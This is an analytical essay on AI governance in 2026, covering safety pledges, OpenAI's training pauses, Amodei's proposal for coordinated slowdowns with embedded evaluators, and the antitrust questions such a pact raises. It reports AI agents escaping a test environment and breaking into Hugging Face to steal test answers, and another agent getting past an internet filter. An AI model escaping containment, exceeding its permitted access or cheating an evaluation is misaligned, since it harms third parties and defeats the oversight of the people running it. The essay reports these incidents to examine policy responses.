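Safety advocates who favour pledges reply that these commitments create standards that legislators can later adopt. Anthropic pointed to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, all of which require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. It said its own policy and similar ones had helped inform these rules. The claim is reasonable, and this influence is a real success for the pledges. Companies had already shown that such frameworks were practical,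 and a legislator who wanted to require one in 2025 could start from several existing ones.

But the duty that Anthropic describes as passing into law is to write and publish a framework, which was never the demanding part. The promise to stop remains voluntary, and Anthropic has abandoned its strongest form. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers those duties, while its Preparedness Framework continues to set out the company's own approach, including where that goes "beyond current legal requirements". So pledges have prepared the way for transparency laws but have so far done much less to bring about a compulsory pause.

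### OpenAI stops alone

In July 2026 OpenAI halted part of its work on new models after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The critics had thought a company under competitive pressure would not do this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the slowdown had included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards for success, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the barriers around its research systems and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

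OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Anthropic, its closest rival, did not join in. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

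The second pause followed another escape, on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company said it would wait until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system against further attacks. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October.

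No regulator ordered either pause. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

These pauses count against the simplest version of the profit-motive objection, that a company in a race will never slow down unless its rivals do. They also count against the industry's own claim that no company can realistically slow down alone, since OpenAI did so for about two weeks.

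It is harder to say that OpenAI acted against its financial interest. Its agents had already broken into another company, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Another escape could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws, so a firm that cared only about profit might well have stopped to repair the fault. The delay to the largest training run is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI was waiting for more evidence that its models behaved as intended rather than just fixing a filter. Even so, OpenAI itself decided how long to wait and when the evidence was good enough.

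The pledge may have contributed to the first pause. OpenAI said it slowed down partly because of the break-in and partly because Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. The 2025 framework called for a halt until the company had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs until they could meet new security requirements, but let jobs that already met them continue. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, and released it soon afterwards with stronger safeguards.

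Defenders of pledges can say the scheme worked as designed, since the model crossed a threshold and the company added safeguards before releasing it. Critics can answer that OpenAI wrote the safeguards for its own most valuable product within weeks and then judged them itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework at the time. An outside body with the power to refuse would have made it easier to tell whether the safeguards were good enough.

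The pledge had less to do with September's pause, which was triggered by a failed barrier. OpenAI had already classed Astra as Critical and released it. The company responded to the episode by proposing a new rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the check earlier, before training and before an escape. OpenAI was still working on the framework, and called full safety cases, the detailed risk arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration.

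A pause that lasted for months while a rival took OpenAI's customers would be much stronger evidence against the profit-motive objection. By December the company was asking for common thresholds that would also bind its competitors. It said its own pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

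## The 2026 proposal that leading companies slow down together

Eight days before OpenAI's second escape in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of its closest rival, called for the leading developers to slow down together, with outside evaluators to check that they did. Leaders of three competing companies endorsed the idea the same day. Critics answered that the industry was once again offering to supervise itself.

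### From a warning in June to a proposal in September

In *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although they said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. People still chose which problems to work on. If AI took over that job too, it could design and build its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark feared that the occasional misbehaviour of current models might then grow worse with each generation until people lost control.

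They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They acknowledged that this would be hard, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and a company that carried on in secret could take the lead. The companies would also have to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would judge.

The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

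The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It had 1,134 signatures when The Next Web covered it in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needed them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. By one count that Mowshowitz quoted, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

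The letter's cautious wording let people sign for different reasons. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao believed the world was already in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive it. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the letter played down the danger. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether it was slightly or almost certainly deadly.

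In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also thought the Hugging Face break-in could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

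Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed early that afternoon. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) wondered whether the four would agree on what "slow" meant.

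### The three steps

Amodei's first step is to place outside evaluators inside each frontier company continuously, with roughly the access of an employee, including an office, a badge and a company laptop. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as a possible evaluator. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Huamani and Chan report that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

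Inspection comes first because an agreement on speed is unlikely to last if companies can hide their internal progress. An evaluator working inside a company might notice cheating months before a release.

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some agreements would be legally difficult and need government support.

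The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China's. Huamani and Chan described several levels of ambition for these agreements. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible, followed by an agreement to test models before release and then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with its deterrent.

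He did not think the steps had to happen strictly in order, but the second step would be limited without the third. American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese competitors. If they slowed by more, he wrote, Chinese projects would "pull ahead".

This is one of his reasons for pacing development rather than halting it. Another is that a halt would delay cures. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment. Under his plan, companies would keep training new models but take the time to make each one safe and have evaluators confirm that it is.

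### Whose interests the plan serves

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous and that slowing down was a good idea. He also thought Amodei was sincere, but he objected to letting the industry decide how the slowdown would work.

He began by saying that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two consecutive profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman had just put off OpenAI's listing, saying that the company had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its listing and raised about $81 billion in November, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

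The listing is good evidence for the profit-motive objection, because Anthropic now answers to shareholders who paid for growth, and its managers will find it harder to accept a costly slowdown. It is weaker evidence that the warning was a sales pitch. Telling prospective shareholders that the company's product should improve more slowly, and that something like it might soon take over the internet, is unlikely to raise the share price unless they expect the slowdown to protect the company's lead. Amodei gave them some reason to expect this when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was probably trying to reassure companies that would otherwise refuse, but the line helps critics who call the proposal a cartel.

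Karpf pointed to Anthropic's profits, whereas Wimbish and Dayen had looked for the motive in its spending. If critics would treat both profits and losses as signs of bad faith, neither is much evidence of why Anthropic made the proposal.

Karpf next argued that every part of the plan benefited Anthropic, which wanted the government to impose on its rivals the tests and audits it already used. This is a fair criticism of the first step, embedding evaluators. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so the step was a smaller change for Anthropic than for a company starting from nothing. A joint speed limit would also tend to preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began.

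Three of Anthropic's closest rivals welcomed the plan within hours, which counts against the narrow version of the charge, that it mainly helped Anthropic against them. Their support is still consistent with a broader version, that the plan suits all the leading companies, either by holding back smaller challengers or, as Doctorow argued of a moratorium, by sparing the leaders the cost of competing. The Next Web noted that critics bring this charge against every safety letter from large AI companies, and called it "a charge, not a proven motive".

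Karpf also expected Anthropic to revise its proposals as soon as they became inconvenient. This is plausible, since the company dropped its promise in February to pause even if its rivals did not.

Defenders of the plan can reply that a warning may be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Some evidence for this warning also comes from sources other than Amodei. The break-in happened at OpenAI, a competitor with no commercial reason to invent it, and Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to say something more alarming than Amodei did. The employees' letter is less independent evidence, because many employees of AI companies own shares in them. But this reply does not answer Karpf, who did not call the warning false. Amodei's interests matter most where he chose the terms, such as who would evaluate his company and who would set the speed.

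### Whether Anthropic could have slowed down alone

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote about the employees' letter, "It is their company. They could just stop." David Sacks made a similar point about Amodei's essay. Berkowitz reported that Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

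A common objection to one company pausing alone is that it falls behind less careful ones. Anthropic had also argued in June that such a pause would only change who was in front, without giving the rest of the world a chance to decide what to do. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop for about two weeks, but Amodei wanted a year or two.

But Amodei's own reasoning about China suggests that Anthropic could have slowed down somewhat on its own. He argued that democracies could safely slow down by as much as they were ahead. By the same logic, if Karpf was right that Anthropic was winning, it could have slowed by as much as it led OpenAI without falling into second place. A delay of a few months would have been too short to replace a joint agreement, but it would have cost Anthropic money and been much better evidence of good faith than an essay. Anthropic did commit to inspection on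 its own, but inspection need not slow it down.

### Bank supervisors and Arthur Andersen

Amodei cited the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replied that the supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that the monitoring works because it is backed by heavy fines. He thought Amodei's scheme was closer to the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in a huge accounting fraud in 2001.

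He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and its competitors were offering top engineers tens or hundreds of millions. He argued that an evaluator who works alongside Anthropic's staff, with the same skills and a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for a job there and will probably not want to make enemies in the meantime. Matching the salaries would not satisfy Karpf, because he expected the money to come from funders with large stakes in Anthropic.

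The Enron comparison raises a bigger problem for the scheme than Karpf suggested. American law required Enron to have an outside audit, but Andersen's audits failed anyway. A common explanation is that Enron chose the firm, paid it, and also bought lucrative consulting from it. A law that made every AI company admit evaluators, as Amodei wanted, could therefore fail in the same way if the companies still chose the evaluators. Unlike Andersen, bank supervisors work for a public authority, and the bank cannot replace them.

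METR's position is somewhere between the two. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was not meaningfully independent, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. In an earlier note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had denied claiming to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

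Money may be less of a problem than Karpf assumed. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should be enough to hire people with more experience than apprentices. But a single nine-figure offer of the kind Karpf described would exceed that total.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The company said evaluators should not hold equity in the firms they assess. The team had six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), at a company with more than 5,000 employees. A Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR published.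 It could still remove certain categories of information, such as customers' data and details of model architectures, but METR could say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified. These terms are better than Arthur Andersen's critics would have predicted. They let METR embarrass Anthropic but don't let METR stop it.

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR gave its main conclusions about risk freely, but disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

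Anthropic's reason makes sense for a company worried about a race, and a company guarding its trade secrets would give the same one. Outsiders must therefore largely take METR's word for its conclusions. The scheme could still work, because a rival deciding whether to slow down needs a trustworthy verdict on Anthropic more than it needs Anthropic's research. But relying on METR's word makes its independence much more important, and Gyges considered that the scheme's weakest point.

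OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo planned to put a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement fell short of what Altman had promised in September, because OpenAI was granting access according to what each assessment needed.

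He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Karpf worried that companies would hire their evaluators one at a time, but a company that can afford it may try to buy the whole firm. A rule against such purchases would be safer than relying on the next firm to refuse too.

### Powers that governments already have

As an alternative, Karpf (2026) argued in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that companies would slow themselves down to avoid being fined out of existence if they were liable for their products' hacking and the government strictly enforced the rules. He also cited Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law and shares responsibility for competition law. Khan had pointed out that the commission could already enforce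 the rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

This approach has an advantage over Amodei's second step because rival companies do not have to agree on a speed. A company that found a safe way to move fast could still do so, which should appeal to antimonopoly critics.

It works less well against the danger Amodei described. Liability usually follows harm, and by his account the Hugging Face break-in did minimal economic damage. Ordinary compensation would have cost OpenAI little, so the fine would have to reflect the harm that might have happened. A company also cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it is worth. Aggressive enforcement depends on a willing government too, and Huamani and Chan listed President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a slowdown.

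Karpf was less fair in writing that Amodei wanted to trust the industry to regulate itself. The employees addressed their letter to the American government, and one signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, said that democratic processes, not individual labs, should settle the pace of progress. Amodei had asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and he included them again in his proposals for legislation in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Karpf's description fits the second step better, because that step gives companies a large part in writing the limits they would have to obey.

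Evaluators could also help regulators impose fines. Hugging Face knew about the July break-in because it was the victim. When a model misbehaves without leaving its developer's computers, nobody outside the company may ever find out, so a regulator could not bring a case. An evaluator inside the company could supply the evidence, provided the company could not remove it from the report.

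## The antitrust exemption and the lawsuit over an alleged slowdown pact

A company can admit an outside evaluator on its own, so the first step of Amodei's plan raises few problems under competition law. His second step, a common limit on speed, would be an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly. In his September essay, he therefore asked the American government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had already made an illegal pact.

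### When slowing down becomes an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Companies can make such an agreement without writing anything down, as long as each commits to a common plan and relies on the others to follow it. A company that slows down for its own reasons has not made an agreement, and neither have rivals that notice and separately decide to do the same.

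Outsiders can rarely tell whether companies agreed to act alike or chose to independently, so courts look for conduct that would make little sense unless a company were counting on its rivals to do the same. Slowing down in a prisoner's dilemma fits that description. Safety advocates use the dilemma to explain why companies need a pact, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use it to argue that companies that slow down together must already have one.

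Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons for making them. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), however, the Supreme Court weighed the effects of a limit on televised college football games because a sports league cannot exist without some cooperation among its teams. It still found the limit illegal. AI companies would struggle to use that exception, since they can sell chatbots without a pact.

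Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. He considered a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, but high if the companies sign a formal agreement. In an intermediate version, each company would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and call the pauses. Felstead found this version easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

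He also pointed out that the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that make a pause likely to last are the best proof that the companies have an agreement.

### Why safety is a weak defence

The companies would reply that they were preventing a catastrophe. The main obstacle to this defense is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete for work on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

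The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself does harm. It therefore did not need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. A defendant may still argue that an agreement makes competition work better. AI companies could say, for example, that customers cannot judge a model's safety and will buy more if the industry has a trustworthy standard. That argument supports a shared safety test much better than a shared limit on how fast companies develop AI.

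The engineers' ban covered simple jobs as well as risky ones, so a pause limited to models that had failed a test would be better targeted than theirs. Felstead also thought a court might be more lenient because a disaster would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the companies. But this may not help much, because protecting bystanders benefits public safety rather than competition, and the engineers had claimed the same kind of benefit.

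The Court said that an industry that believes competition is unsuited to it should make that case to Congress, which can grant an exemption.

### What rivals may already do together

Antitrust law lets companies lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors, so the leading AI companies can jointly ask Congress to slow them all down. The exemption does not protect an agreement among the companies to slow down in the meantime.

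Competitors may write technical standards and do some research together. Under a 1993 statute and a 2004 amendment, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research and to the bodies that develop standards, and participants who notify the government face lower damages. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (April 2026), Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, urged the antitrust agencies to expressly protect shared safety tests, incident reports and measures against misuse. Abbott is generally friendly to business collaboration and worried that vague rules would deter useful projects. Yet he excluded "naked agreements" on output from his proposed protections, and a joint pause might well count as one.

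Companies can also use safety standards to exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit brought new members to a fire-safety association's meeting to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying. Some of the concerns about plastic may have been genuine, but the voters had a financial interest in the result. An AI standard written by the largest developers would raise the same worry.

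Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The government can also sponsor an agreement itself. The Defense Production Act, for instance, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement that officials have approved and supervise. Miller concluded in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes give AI companies more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. That is probably right about testing and sharing information, but a binding limit on speed is much harder to fit into most of these routes.

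### A pact can pay even if AI is harmless

Suppose two labs sell rival chatbots. Each earns 10 when both develop at the same speed, whatever that speed is. Racing costs a lab 4 in extra chips and salaries, and a lab that races alone takes 5 from the other.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 10, 10 | 5, 11 |
| **A goes fast** | 11, 5 | 6, 6 |

If both labs race, neither wins customers from the other, so each spends 4 without any gain and is left with 6. A lab that races alone earns 10 plus 5 minus 4, or 11. The labs are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and both would prefer a pact.

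These numbers don't include any danger from AI, so each lab would gain 4 from a pact even if AI were completely safe. Doctorow made the same point about a moratorium. If racing also exposed each lab to an expected loss of 2 from accidents, each would gain 6 from the pact. The labs would want the pact in either case, so we can't tell from their support whether it is a safety measure or a cartel.

To find out, we also have to count the effects on people outside the labs. Suppose racing is worth 12 to the labs and 12 to their customers, while the pact is worth 20 to the labs and nothing to customers. The pact then works like an ordinary cartel, because customers lose 12 and the labs gain only 8. But if racing also imposes an expected harm of more than 4 on the general public, society is better off with the pact. The labs still gain at their customers' expense, so the same pact can be both profitable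 collusion and a worthwhile safety measure.

Some evidence would help distinguish the two motives. If each lab had to pay the 4 it saved into a public fund, the pact would leave it with 6, the same as racing. A lab that still wanted the pact must value something besides the savings, such as avoiding a disaster or improving its reputation. The pact's terms would also help, since a safety pact should apply to dangerous models, end when the danger has been dealt with, and leave the labs free to compete on everything else, whereas a cartel would also profit from delaying harmless products. Outsiders could check whether subscription prices rose after the slowdown, whether the labs tried to bring in small rivals with harmless models, and whether someone other than the labs decided when the pact ended. Private emails about why the labs wanted the pact might be better evidence, and a lawsuit is one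 of the few ways to get them.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The four plaintiffs sued on 18 September in federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* described them as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They are asking for a jury trial, an injunction and triple damages.

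The plaintiffs argue that competition would have given them better AI sooner, so an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable. They object to the "shortcut" of replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies lobbying for regulation or asking for an antitrust exemption. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies controlled its safety, which is close to what some left critics fear.

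The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptances. They also emphasize that two days after Amodei asked for a waiver, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The following day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies understood they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

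The replies to Amodei are fairly weak evidence of an agreement. Nobody named a speed, a starting date or a duration, and people often praise a proposal without committing to it. A careful company would also ask for a waiver before making a deal. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes contact between three of the four companies, but the plaintiffs would have to show that the contact concerned speed. Altman had said that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence", which could easily mean arranging inspections.

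The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July petition, which mentions "intense competitive pressure". The petition is a request to the government, and the companies' lawyers will say the law protects such requests. The petition could still help the plaintiffs argue that no company would slow down much unless it expected its rivals to do the same.

Harm to consumers looks like the weakest part of the case. Even when an agreement is illegal per se, a private plaintiff seeking damages must prove a loss. These plaintiffs sued within a week of the essay, before they could point to a model that the alleged pact had delayed. They would have to show what the companies would have released without a pact, when, and how much it would have been worth to someone paying a fixed monthly price. OpenAI's first pause does not help them much, because it began before the essay and followed a break-in by the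 company's own agents. An injunction may be easier to get, since it requires only a threatened loss, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove an agreement.

A federal judge in California has dismissed an antitrust claim that ChatGPT users brought against Microsoft over its cloud-computing deal with OpenAI, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That deal was very different from the slowdown pact alleged in *Buist*, so the ruling is of little use in predicting how *Buist* will be decided. At the start of December 2026, *Buist* was still at an early stage, with no reported ruling on its merits.

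### The exemption proposed in Congress

On 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei asked for a waiver, the Democratic senator Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced a Senate bill to create an antitrust exemption, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). They presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese developers, who send American models millions of queries and train their own models on the answers. Schiff's office named Google, the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety among the bill's supporters in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). In September, Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

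One of the Schiff-Banks bill's two main clauses lets companies share information about serious AI security risks, including theft by foreign rivals, help with making weapons, and the loss of human control. The other lets them agree to delay or limit AI to reduce those risks. This second clause covers development, training and testing as well as deployment, although the senators' press release described it as covering the "deployment of high-risk AI models". Because the listed risks include AI that dangerously improves itself, the clause could cover much of the slowdown that Amodei proposed.

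Before beginning a joint delay, companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. If someone sued them, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was their "exclusive purpose", with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. The Attorney General could seek an injunction if they failed to prove this, or if the delay was likely to increase the overall danger.

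These are real safeguards, but the bill still gives the companies a lot of freedom. They would have to notify the department but not wait for its approval. The bill sets no time limit on a delay and does not require an outside inspector. The public could not see the notices, so a customer might not know there was anything to challenge.

The drafting also has a gap. The list of things the exemption does not permit, including price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up a market, applies only to the information-sharing clause. The other clause covers only delays and limits on AI, so it would still not protect an agreement on prices, but it might protect one that divides a market. If one company agreed to hold back its biology model and another its hacking model, each might be left with a market to itself. The companies would still have to prove an exclusive safety purpose, but applying the list to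 both clauses would be a simple way to close the gap.

The exclusive-purpose test is also hard to apply, because the pact in the two-lab example saves each lab 4 even if the labs' only motive is safety. A strict judge could treat those savings as a second purpose and reject nearly every pact, while a lenient one might accept any pact with a plausible safety memo.

### The antimonopoly case against an exemption

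Hanley and Rao called the exemption request "a ruse" in the Washington Monthly on 7 October. They also proposed their own way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They are open to talks between the companies, but they expect proper governance to come from the state.

The best evidence for calling the request a ruse is Altman's statement that the companies could start work without an exemption. If existing law already lets them share test results and warn each other about attacks, an exemption would mainly add permission to limit output. Safety talks can also include protections against collusion. Abbott suggested using independent administrators, combining or anonymising data, and restricting who can see it. An administrator could tell every company about a dangerous flaw without revealing anyone's release dates.

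But "ruse" implies that the companies are hiding what they want, and Amodei asked openly for help with limits on pace. He may be wrong that companies should be allowed to coordinate on such limits, but arguing that they can already exchange safety information does not address his request.

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and antimonopoly campaigner, argued in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the exemption was one of several attempts to free AI from ordinary law, along with a special regulator and a ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. She traced the habit to Section 230, the American law that for three decades protected internet platforms from many lawsuits over their users' posts. She also thought people in AI knew a lot about forecasting but very little about law, and that immunity could be worth trillions of dollars to them.

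Teachout mainly argued that liability already discourages dangerous products, partly by frightening investors. If a company tells investors that its product may destroy civilisation, they should refuse to fund it. If it conceals the risk, regulators can block its share offering. She said collusion would weaken this pressure by letting the largest companies form a cartel. Negligence law, for example, often compares a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. If the leading companies agreed on what was normal, each could cite the others in its defence.

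Anthropic's share offering succeeded two months after Amodei's warning, which suggests that the pressure on investors is still weak. Teachout could reply that this is why she wants stronger liability, including more rights for individuals to sue and better protection for whistleblowers. She also wants new safety laws that build on existing ones.

She also wanted state attorneys general and private citizens to be able to enforce the law, so that an industry could not escape it by winning over one federal agency. That concern is a strong objection to the Schiff-Banks bill, which sends the notices to a single department and keeps them secret. If that department were friendly to the companies, nobody else would be in a good position to object.

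### The administration's "moat-digging" charge

President Trump's officials were hostile to the exemption too. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration had described the companies' request in those terms. In business slang, a moat is something that protects a company from competitors.

A month earlier, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson had said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let the existing companies cooperate. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and that Trump would set the policy.

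Antimonopoly critics agree with Ferguson about the exemption but mostly disagree with him about regulation. He treats the companies' support for new rules as part of the scheme, a version of the argument that legislation entrenches incumbents. Teachout, by contrast, wanted existing law "radically" strengthened. The administration also wanted American companies to stay ahead of China, so it would not have welcomed a slowdown even without a cartel. A strict safety law with no exemption would give the left much of what it wanted, but Ferguson would probably still be suspicious of it.

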